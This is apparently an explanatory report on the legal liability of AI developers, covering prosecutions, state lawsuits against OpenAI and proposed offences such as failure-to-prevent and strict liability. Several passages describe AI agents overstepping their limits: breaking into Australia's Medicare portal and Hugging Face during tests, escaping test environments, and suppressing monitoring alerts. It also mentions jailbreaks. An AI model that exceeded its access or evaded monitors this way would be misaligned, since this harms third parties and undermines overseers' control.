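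Federal safety investigators published their findings eight months after the prosecutor cleared Uber. They reported that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. They named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing cause. These findings might not have changed the prosecutor's mind, but a reckless-homicide case against a developer would need evidence of this kind.

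Vasquez was also a convenient defendant, because Uber had put her in the car to watch the road. An AI agent that works through the night has no one assigned to watch it in the same way. Prosecutors would have to consider whoever was on call, who may be quite junior, or the people who decided that so little supervision was enough.

### When a user commits the crime

A person who uses a chatbot to plan a poisoning is as guilty as one who uses a library. Whether the developer is also liable usually depends on the law of aiding and abetting. Under US federal law, a prosecutor must show that the developer did something to help the crime and wanted it to succeed. A company with hundreds of millions of users knows that some of them are criminals, but that knowledge is far from enough to show that it wanted their crimes to succeed.

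The case against Backpage, a classified-advertising website, shows what it takes to prove a company's criminal purpose. According to Just Security, prosecutors alleged that staff edited prostitution advertisements to remove explicit language and then published them, coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators, and limited how many reports of child exploitation went to the national clearing house. Prosecutors brought charges under the Travel Act, which requires an intent to promote or facilitate unlawful activity, a standard similar to that for aiding and abetting. Two officers pleaded guilty and testified against the others. In 2023 a jury convicted two more on dozens of counts, some of them under the Travel Act. Despite this evidence, the jury convicted Michael Lacey, a co-founder, of only one count, for money laundering, and could not agree on most of the rest.

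In 2014 federal prosecutors charged FedEx with conspiring to distribute drugs for illegal online pharmacies. They alleged that officials had repeatedly warned the company and that it kept delivering even after learning that pharmacy owners had been arrested. Four days into the trial, the government dropped the case without explanation. The judge had doubted whether prosecutors could prove intent, and had asked to hear from two drug-enforcement agents who had been in regular contact with FedEx but had never told it to stop. FedEx had carried the pharmacies' parcels the same way it carried other customers' parcels. Its rival UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations, so even a weak criminal case can be expensive for a company.

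*Twitter v. Taamneh* was a civil case, so the plaintiffs had less to prove than a prosecutor would. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their services. In 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The companies did not meet that standard by offering everybody the same service and doing too little to remove terrorists from it.

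A general-purpose chatbot resembles FedEx much more than Backpage. That would change if a developer removed a safeguard to attract fraudsters, or if its staff taught customers how to get forbidden answers. A few states also have a lesser offence that requires only knowledge. In Arizona, a person commits facilitation by knowingly giving someone the means for a crime while knowing that he intends to commit it. But the developer would have to know about a particular person's plan, so a general awareness of misuse would not be enough there either.

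Federal prosecutors have signalled caution about charging developers. In an August 2025 speech on digital assets, Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He added that developers of neutral tools should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse of them. The speech doesn't bind later federal prosecutors or any state prosecutors. It also gives little guidance about AI agents that commit a break-in themselves, because no customer has misused them.

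### The investigations of 2026

Two American states have opened criminal investigations that test different parts of this law. Prosecutors investigate to learn whether they have a case, and many investigations end without charges.

Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI concerns a user's crime. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured five at Florida State University. A year later the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an inquiry into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *Florida launches investigation into ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, over alleged risks to minors*. The inquiry at first dealt mainly with risks to minors and national security, but Uthmeier also said that the accused gunman may have used ChatGPT. He opened the criminal investigation that same month, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. OpenAI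 replied that ChatGPT was "not responsible for this terrible crime" and that hundreds of millions of people use it for legitimate purposes.

If Florida relies on aiding and abetting, OpenAI can point to FedEx and *Taamneh*. Florida could also use its manslaughter statute, which covers deaths caused by "culpable negligence" and does not require that OpenAI wanted anyone to die. Causation would then be a serious problem for the prosecutor, because the gunman's own decision to shoot came between the chatbot's answers and the deaths. The lawyer Gary Rinkerman also identifies a dispute over whether liability for a chatbot's answers would restrict free expression. His *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* leaves open whether others will follow Florida.

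Evidence about a particular user would be more damaging to a developer than evidence about users in general. According to Engadget, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that in 2025 OpenAI flagged the account of the alleged mass shooter in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but did not alert the police. The company later agreed to new policies on working with Canadian law enforcement. Even in such a case, silence alone would rarely count as helping the crime, because common-law countries generally impose no duty to report a stranger's possible crime.

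Arizona's investigation concerns agents acting on their own. On 18 November 2026 its attorney general, Kris Mayes, said her office was investigating OpenAI and other companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that she named neither the other companies nor the banks, and that OpenAI did not immediately comment. Arizona's computer-tampering law is somewhat wider than the federal one because it covers recklessly disrupting computer services without authority. That could help prosecutors if an agent knocked a bank's systems offline, but not if it gained access without disrupting anything. Mayes also said her office was asking whether violations were continuing, which matters because a company can less easily claim to be surprised by an incident after earlier ones.

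French prosecutors have used stronger investigative powers in a case involving another developer's chatbot. In February 2026 they searched the Paris offices of the social network X and summoned its owner, Elon Musk, for a voluntary interview. Their inquiry included allegations that Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, produced sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial. Allegations about a chatbot's output raise different questions from a break-in.

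Australia brought no charges over what looked like a straightforward intrusion by an AI agent. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending during an internal test. When the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance programme, did not provide the information it sought, the agent "effectively hacked" its way in, according to the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. It read non-public files and wrote others to an internal server, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). OpenAI noticed in August and told the government on 10 September. It said that it had found no evidence of access to patient records and that its models "took actions we did not intend" (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

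Lack of intent is a strong defence in Australia, where the basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Marles said a government task force would examine what it means to gain access "albeit in an unintended way". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the task force would consider whether to involve the police (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). The Australian Federal Police later told a parliamentary inquiry that it had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article copied by the news aggregator HeadTopics. That is a weak reason, given that the government had known about the breach since September.

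By 10 November the *Guardian* had reported that OpenAI would face no criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says reporters asked Albanese whether the company had avoided penalties because it had broken no law, and he did not answer directly. The same day, his government accepted a recommendation to consider a new offence of failing to prevent an AI model's harmful conduct. Home affairs minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

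## What new crimes have been proposed?

Several proposals resemble Australia's idea of an offence of failing to prevent an AI model's harmful conduct. Most address the gap in accountability when an AI agent does harm and no person involved has a guilty mind. Some would punish a company for failing to prevent the harm, and others would treat the agent's acts as the company's own. A ban on dangerous development could apply before anyone is hurt. None of the proposals below was law by late November 2026.

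### Failing to prevent harm

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes the most complete proposed offence. Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer, led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences as a policy adviser in Australia. He also supports civil claims, but argues that damages only move money between two parties, whereas a conviction publicly condemns what the company did.

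His template is section 199 of Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Suppose a salesman at a large insurer lies to customers so that the insurer will sell more policies. The prosecutor must prove that the salesman committed fraud, but not that any director knew about it. The insurer is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

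Slabe replaces the salesman with an AI system. The state would have to prove that:

- the system's conduct caused harm above a threshold in the statute; and
- the defendant company developed and deployed the system, which includes using it internally.

The prosecutor would not need to show that the system knew or intended anything, or that its conduct matched an existing crime such as hacking. The company could still avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

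Slabe doesn't suggest an amount for the fine. He is more interested in court orders that withdraw a model, withhold one of its capabilities, or put the company on probation while it builds a supervised compliance programme. The offence covers only companies, whereas the Australian workplace laws he worked on allow up to 25 years in prison for officers.

Slabe finds American precedents in *Dotterweich* and *Park*, and in the federal crime of wilfully failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, which was central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024. The TD Bank case is a weaker precedent than it looks, because that crime requires wilfulness and his proposed offence does not.

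### Applying it to the Hugging Face break-in

A new offence could not cover what happened in July 2026. But suppose the same break-in happened after a legislature had adopted Slabe's proposal.

The prosecutor would start with the harm, and the result could depend entirely on the threshold, which Slabe leaves blank. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in did far less harm than that. If the threshold were $1 million in losses, the prosecutor would add up what Hugging Face spent on its recovery. Proving that OpenAI's agents were responsible would be easy, because OpenAI has said they were.

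The prosecutor would next have to show that OpenAI had developed and deployed the system. The company built the model but had not released it. Slabe's definition of deployment includes using a system internally, though OpenAI's lawyers could argue that testing a model isn't using it. A legislature should mention testing explicitly.

OpenAI would then have to prove that its precautions were reasonable. It could point to the restrictions on the agents' internet access, the monitoring tool that raised the alarm in June, and the repairs it made before resuming tests in July. The prosecutor could cite in reply the warnings from late May and June and the week OpenAI took to learn of the breach.

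Neither side would have to prove what a particular manager understood, which is the hardest question under existing law. The jury would judge the precautions as a whole. On the public record, OpenAI would probably struggle to explain why it kept testing agents' hacking ability after it knew they could get out, although internal evidence might help it.

### Treating the agent's acts as the company's

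Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, would change the general rule on corporate liability instead of creating a new offence. *Who Pays for AI Injury?* (Diamantis, 2020) describes a factory robot that bypassed safety protocols, entered an unauthorised area and killed a worker, Wanda Holbrook. A court dismissed the wrongful-death suit. Diamantis argues that the law treats employees' acts as the company's because the company controls employees and benefits from their work. For the same reasons, he would treat an algorithm's conduct as the company's own if the company controls the algorithm and seeks to benefit from it.

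Both conditions must hold. A shop that relies on someone else's search engine would not be liable for what the search engine does, because the shop benefits from it but cannot repair it. Diamantis went on to argue in *Employed Algorithms* (2022) that the law should treat software that meets both conditions as an employee for liability purposes.

Under this approach, OpenAI itself broke into Hugging Face, because it built and monitored its agents, could shut them down, and ran the test to learn something useful. But the main American hacking offence requires intentional access. According to Slabe, Diamantis would infer a company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, which may be hard to prove. A prosecutor would have plenty of conduct to cite here, since about 700 agents joined the attack. Still, it would be hard to argue that OpenAI intended the attack, because it had meant its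 agents to attack only test targets.

Slabe also objects that such a rule ignores precautions. If an agent breaks into a bank, the company's liability is the same whether its safeguards were excellent or non-existent. American companies already face this problem when their employees commit crimes. Federal prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it, but a company would rather have a legal defence than rely on a prosecutor's discretion.

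American judges largely created respondeat superior, so they could extend it as Diamantis proposes without waiting for a legislature. In an Oxford Law Blogs (2019) summary of an earlier article, he warned that automation would increasingly protect companies from liability if the law continued to equate corporate misconduct with employee misconduct.

### When an AI agent hires people

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers AI agents that recruit people through online labour platforms such as Fiverr. An agent planning a robbery might pay one person to rent a van and another to collect a parcel, without telling either what the jobs are for.

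Krook asks whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired person would be liable in each of five scenarios. Of the 20 answers, one is a clear yes, ten depend on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine are no or close to it. Those nine overstate the gap in the law, because five of them concern the AI agent, and no current law can convict software. Most of the other four concern developers.

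Krook suggests two reforms for developers. One borrows an Australian approach called systems intentionality, in which a court infers a company's state of mind from its systems, policies and practices. A developer with a poor safety culture and no proper testing could count as reckless even if no individual employee was. This deals with knowledge scattered across a large company while leaving the burden of proof on the prosecutor. It would work less well against a company like OpenAI, which had monitoring and restrictions that failed.

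Krook would also create strict liability offences for developers whose agents cause "systemic risks", meaning large-scale damage to societies, economies or infrastructure. He compares these developers to chemical manufacturers who let poison into waterways. He names no penalty, and it isn't clear how strict the offence would be, because he also suggests holding developers responsible for not having proper safeguards. He admits that users can still jailbreak models (trick them into ignoring their restrictions) despite more than twenty years of safety research.

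### Florida's proposal

On 8 September 2026 Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, called for criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes. Under existing Florida law, a person who helps a murderer can be guilty of the murder. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* quotes him saying that "if that bot were a person", it would face a first-degree murder charge.

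Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier's proposal would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI product that participates in a crime, according to CBS News' *Florida AG proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Uthmeier is targeting companies with "practical control" over the product's design, training, deployment and safety settings. They could face heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of their business in the state.

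WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* reported that the legislation was still undrafted when Uthmeier announced it, and The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) said his office had not released full legislative language. Legislators cannot consider a bill before March 2027 unless the governor calls a special session.

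The missing text matters. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* pointed out that it is unclear how prosecutors would decide that an AI product had "participated" in a crime, or what legal standard would apply. According to WLRN, the accused Florida State University gunman asked ChatGPT when the campus was busiest. Thousands of students might ask the same thing, so if the law required no guilty mind, a company could be criminally liable for an answer that looked harmless.

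Uthmeier may intend to require some proof of fault, because he said his office was looking into how much executives knew. His separate Safe Screens Act, a child-safety proposal from October, would impose fines of up to $50,000 for each "knowing or reckless" violation, according to Biometric Update's *Florida proposes Safe Screens Act to put age assurance on social media*.

The September proposal might not cover the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's agents had no human criminal to help. Uthmeier described an AI that acts as an accomplice and "walks someone through the plan" (quoted in MLex's *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says* (2026)).

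### Crimes that need no harm

Prosecutors could act before a disaster if a legislature banned or capped advanced AI development and made breaking the rule a crime. Drink-driving laws similarly let police arrest a driver who is over the limit before he hits anyone. A prosecutor would only have to show that a company had carried out a forbidden training run. Companies plan such runs carefully, so they would find it hard to claim ignorance.

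One draft treaty would ban AI systems above a computing limit, but it doesn't define a crime. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that states prohibit AI systems developed using more than 10^24 floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic) and regulate those between 10^21 and 10^24. States would also ban human-level AI and anything more capable. The treaty would bind only states, requiring each to take "appropriate measures" to enforce it, and it specifies no offence, defence or sentence. If a state signed the treaty but never passed a law to enforce it, a company there could exceed the cap without committing a crime.

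The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of Miotti's models, goes further by requiring its members to pass criminal laws that bind people and companies. The American law allows imprisonment for any number of years, and life imprisonment or the death penalty if someone is killed.

It also shows how far a broadly worded criminal law can reach. Federal prosecutors used it against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had put irritant chemicals on the doorknob of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In 2014 the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction, ruling that Congress had not meant the law to cover such a case.

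Miotti's ban would be even broader if a legislature copied it word for word into a criminal code, because it covers possession and use as well as development. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2×10^25 operations, twenty times the cap, so an office worker who used it to tidy up a letter would be breaking the law. A sensible offence would apply only to the organisations that train such models. It would also need clear notice of any change to the cap, since Miotti expects states to lower it as AI methods improve.

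Legislators could choose milder offences that apply even when no harm results. Slabe says the FRONTIER Act, a bill recently introduced in the US House, would require transparency reports, incident reporting and independent audits. He would accept liability without proof of fault for breaches of duties like these, such as releasing a model without a required audit.

### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | What the prosecutor must prove | Defence | Whom it reaches | Penalty |
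|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slabe: failure to prevent harm | An AI system caused harm above a threshold, and the company developed and deployed it | The company proves reasonable precautions and due diligence | Companies | Fine not specified; orders to withdraw models or reform |
| Diamantis: AI conduct as corporate conduct | The company controlled and sought to benefit from the AI, plus the elements of an existing crime | Whatever the existing crime allows | Companies | That of the existing crime |
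| Krook: strict liability for systemic risks | The developer's agent caused a systemic risk | None specified | Developers, with separate offences for users and hired people | Not specified |
| Florida attorney general: AI that aids crime | An AI product "participated" in a crime; standard of fault unknown | None announced | Companies that own, control or distribute the product | Fines, payments to victims, monitoring, suspension in Florida |
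| Miotti: compute cap | Left to each state | Left to each state | States directly; companies only through national law | None in the treaty |

### Burden of proof, vague standards and lost work

Slabe describes his proposed offence as negligence with the burden of persuasion reversed, and the reversal could change verdicts. Jurors who thought there was a 40% chance that a company's precautions were reasonable would have to convict under Slabe's rule, but they would have to acquit in an ordinary criminal trial, because 40% is far more than a reasonable doubt.

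He argues that the company should bear the burden of proof because it holds the evidence. American constitutional law sometimes allows this. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed a state to make a murder defendant prove that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance. As a compromise, a legislature could require the company to produce evidence of its precautions, and then require the prosecutor to prove beyond reasonable doubt that they were inadequate. That would bring the company's records into court with less risk of convicting a careful company.

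The proposed offence would not settle what counts as "reasonable", which is hard to decide when even developers disagree about which safeguards work. British experience with a similar bribery offence is not very reassuring. In 2018 a London jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment firm, even though it had reported the bribes to the police. The firm had relied mostly on general rules about honesty and had no specific anti-bribery policy. Official guidance would help honest companies, but it could become a checklist that falls behind the technology.

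Slabe includes a defence mainly because he thinks convicting careful developers along with negligent ones would deter some useful work. Society loses very little when some shipments of nuclear waste are deterred, he argues, but AI has a far wider range of good uses. He says a responsible developer would have little to worry about. That is probably true of a large company with a legal department. A small one might be just as careful but have fewer records to prove it, and Slabe doesn't adopt section 199's exemption for smaller organisations.

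The offence he proposes could also discourage testing. If a company can be guilty because of an accident during an internal test, its lawyers may advise it to run fewer of the dangerous tests, and it would then release models it understands less well. A legislature could reduce this risk by stating that a company that skips important tests has not taken reasonable precautions.

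## Can victims or governments sue instead?

Prosecutors would need new statutes for most of those offences, but victims and governments can already sue. They have less to prove than a prosecutor, and for some civil claims it doesn't matter what anyone at the company knew. Such suits could work tolerably well after an ordinary-sized accident. No company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe, however, so several proposals would charge developers for the risk in some other way.

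### Negligence

A plaintiff who claims negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss. Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July break-in. OpenAI admits that its agents broke in, and Hugging Face can add up its recovery costs. The dispute would be about breach, especially whether a careful company would have kept testing after the alarm of 27 June. Hugging Face could demand OpenAI's internal records before trial.

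People harmed only indirectly have weaker claims. In 2015 a gas storage well at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, began leaking. Thousands of residents had to leave their homes, and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the businesses could not recover purely financial losses by suing for negligence. If an AI agent disabled a bank's systems for a week, the bank could probably sue, but a shop whose card payments failed might get nothing.

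Under negligence law, a developer also owes victims nothing if it takes every precaution that a court considers reasonable and a disaster happens anyway. Courts usually ask whether the developer took particular precautions, such as properly sealing a test network, and seldom ask whether it should have trained the model at all.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Under product liability law, a company that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries the product causes, including injuries to bystanders. If the defect is a manufacturing flaw, such as a cracked bottle, the company is liable however careful it was. If the defect is a dangerous design, many American courts require the plaintiff to show that a safer design was feasible, so much of the argument is again about whether the company took reasonable care.

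Lawyers still disagree about whether a chatbot is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide, but the parties settled before trial. In suits over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company isn't liable for a criminal's use of factual information, Field (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The victims' families and survivors amended their claims, and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

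The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive settles the question by expressly treating software, including AI, as a product. It also lets courts presume a defect if a company withholds relevant evidence. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It would be a poor fit for the Hugging Face break-in, however, because OpenAI had not put its internal research model on any market.

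### Florida's suit

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Four of the ten claims allege unfair or deceptive trade practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. Negligence and product liability account for two claims each, and the last two allege public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation. The state wants damages, a court order, OpenAI's gains from the alleged misconduct and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

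The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged suicides and helped mass shooters, and that OpenAI marketed it as safe and reliable while knowing it was dangerous. It also accuses Altman of "reckless and willful conduct". To tie him to the company's conduct, Florida alleges that he personally decided which ChatGPT features went into production.

The defendants had moved the case to federal court, but in September a federal judge sent it back to state court, ruling that the federal court had no jurisdiction over state consumer-protection claims even if they relied on breaches of federal law (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026)). Florida won the dispute over where to hold the case, but the judge did not decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

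On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, which would restrict OpenAI before any trial. OpenAI would have to stop developing new models unless it had independent safeguards and approval. It would also have to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, warn users of the risks at each login, and prevent the chatbot from using first-person language, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). A party asking for an injunction normally has to show that it will otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. Uthmeier argues that the state is exempt from this requirement because the consumer-protection statute expressly authorises injunctions, and that he therefore needs to show only a substantial likelihood of winning.

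The motion relies heavily on AI executives' requests for regulation. WLRN quoted its description of the defendants: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards. It said it would work with Florida on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". No ruling on the motion was publicly known by late November.

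The request to halt development looks like the hardest part to win. Most of the suit is about what OpenAI told Floridians about ChatGPT and what the chatbot said to them. A judge who accepted those claims could easily order clearer warnings or keep children off the service. Stopping engineers in California from training a model that nobody in Florida has used is a much bigger step, and the judge would have to decide who was qualified to approve the next model. OpenAI's pause shows that stopping is feasible, but it also makes an emergency order seem less urgent.

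### Public nuisance and California's suit

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as clean air or a passable road. The classic example is a factory that fills a town with smoke. The government can sue without waiting for each resident to do so, and the court usually orders the defendant to stop the nuisance or pay to clean it up.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made this claim against OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its commercial arm on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs that they had escaped. It also says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's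 press statement called the break-in one of "80 known incidents", but International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

His other claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. He cites an October report in which OpenAI said agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also accuses the company of stonewalling his subpoenas by sending blog posts and redacted letters.

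Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI implement monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation.

The size of that penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control and fined both defendants for each, the total would be $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. Penalties for misleading statements can be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but there were more than 240,000 violations. For a comparable penalty, Bonta would need to identify a similarly large number of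 statements by OpenAI about its testing, but most ChatGPT users have probably never read one.

Courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance extends. California's courts applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, and the companies eventually settled for $305 million. Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. Bonta has an advantage over states that sue about chatbots, because he is complaining about what OpenAI does in its own test environment, which is closer to the smoking factory than to a product that customers take home. But a nuisance must affect a considerable number of people, and known break-ins have affected a limited number of organisations, so he relies heavily on the danger to everybody else who uses the internet.

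CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, complained that the state seemed to be singling the company out for a problem all the big AI developers had found. He pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Saying that other developers found the same problem does little to answer the claim that OpenAI misled people. It could also backfire, because the usual reason for imposing strict liability is that no company can control the danger with reasonable care.

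For now, the largest sums at stake are in lawsuits over children's use of chatbots. Oregon sued OpenAI a day after California did, seeking at least $2.035 billion, partly for negligence and public nuisance, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). Oregon reportedly based that figure on how many of the state's children use ChatGPT or have access to it.

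### Abnormally dangerous activities

A company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage it causes even if it did everything right. American courts apply this rule to a short list of activities they call abnormally dangerous. Under the American Law Institute's most recent restatement of the law, such an activity must not be in common usage and must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

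Frontier development arguably meets both conditions. Few companies train such models, although hundreds of millions of people use them, and the companies' own researchers say they don't know how to make much more capable models safe. But judges have been reluctant to add activities to the list. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for shipping a toxic, flammable chemical by rail through the Chicago area. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that the chemical had probably leaked because somebody was careless with the tank car, so negligence law could deal with it. OpenAI could likewise argue that negligence law can deal with a badly sealed test network. The risk that a model far more capable than people will escape from a well-sealed network is a better candidate for strict liability, but a court would struggle to assess that risk before such an escape had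 happened.

Legislators could settle the matter by statute. Under the model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a frontier developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any of the following, in one event or over twelve months:

- at least 100 deaths or more than 500 serious injuries
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
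- at least $1 billion in property damage

The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, would apply the rule only to general-purpose models that are capable of such harm and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Victims could sue alone or in class actions without proving a defect, and a company could not defend itself by saying the model acted on its own. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, a victim could collect full damages from any one of them, and the developers would divide the cost among themselves. Companies that only use or distribute the model would be exempt, and a developer could not shift the cost to them by contract.

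Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run or modify it, would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by modified versions. This is likely to be the most disputed part of the institute's proposal. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected to a milder 2024 California bill partly because developers cannot predict every use of their models. The institute's computing threshold spares the students and small start-ups she was worried about, but a large company still can't recall weights it has published, so it might stop publishing them. Supporters of the proposal could reasonably reply that developers should take more care before releasing a model because they can't recall it if it proves dangerous.

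The bill's thresholds are also a problem because they are so high. A developer whose model caused 99 deaths would be subject only to existing law, and the Hugging Face break-in would fall far below the thresholds. The bill would therefore seldom lead to a judgment before the kind of disaster it is meant to prevent.

### Paying after a small accident for a large risk

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to make AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. He notes that some AI risks are practically uninsurable. A catastrophe could be too big for any company or insurer to pay for, and might leave no courts to hear the claims. He suggests that courts award punitive damages, a payment on top of compensation for the victim's loss, when a developer causes a smaller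 accident that could easily have been much worse.

Suppose a company releases a model with a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The calculation then goes like this:

1. The accident has an expected cost of $1 million (1% of $100 million). Ordinary damages make the company pay that.
2. The catastrophe has an expected cost of $1 billion (0.01% of $10 trillion). The company will never pay most of that, because it could not survive the judgment.
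3. A court can charge the company for the second risk only if the accident happens, which it does one time in a hundred. To make the company bear $1 billion on average, the court must award 100 times as much, or $100 billion.

A company that expects this rule to apply would spend up to about $1 billion to remove the risk of catastrophe, while ordinary damages give it almost no financial reason to spend anything.

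The method depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. The right award falls to $10 billion if that probability was really 0.001%, and rises to $1 trillion if it was 0.1%. Expert witnesses could easily disagree by that much. The method also requires a real connection between the accident and the catastrophe. Otherwise, a company might fix a bug that makes agents delete customers' files, and so face fewer lawsuits and pay less, without making the agents any less likely to escape.

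American courts would also have to change the purpose of punitive damages, which they normally reserve for malicious or reckless behaviour. Weil would allow them without either. The courts would have to decide who gets the money as well, since a victim who lost $100 million has no obvious claim to a further $100 billion. States could solve this by taking a share, as several already do with some punitive awards.

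### The constitutional limit

The US Supreme Court has held that grossly excessive punitive damages violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996) it rejected a $2 million award to a man whose new car was worth $4,000 less because BMW had repainted it without telling him. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) it said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the victim's loss would be constitutional.

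In the example, $100 billion is 1,000 times the loss. If punitive damages are capped at nine times the loss, a court could award at most $900 million. Since the accident has a 1% chance of happening, the company would expect to pay $9 million, less than 1% of the $1 billion the risk is worth.

A plaintiff could cite *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage if it had succeeded. An award of $100 billion looks modest next to a potential loss of $10 trillion. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court said that juries may not punish a defendant for injuring people who are not part of the case, and that would include almost everyone a catastrophe would hurt. Juries may still consider the risk to others when judging how blameworthy the conduct was, but a $100 billion award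 would very probably fail under current law.

A legislature could avoid some of these problems by having the state collect the money as a civil penalty under a published formula. The Court's single-digit guideline applies to punitive damages that juries award to private plaintiffs. A government penalty must instead not be grossly disproportionate to the offence. No court has applied that test to a $100 billion penalty for a risk that never came about.

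### When the company cannot pay

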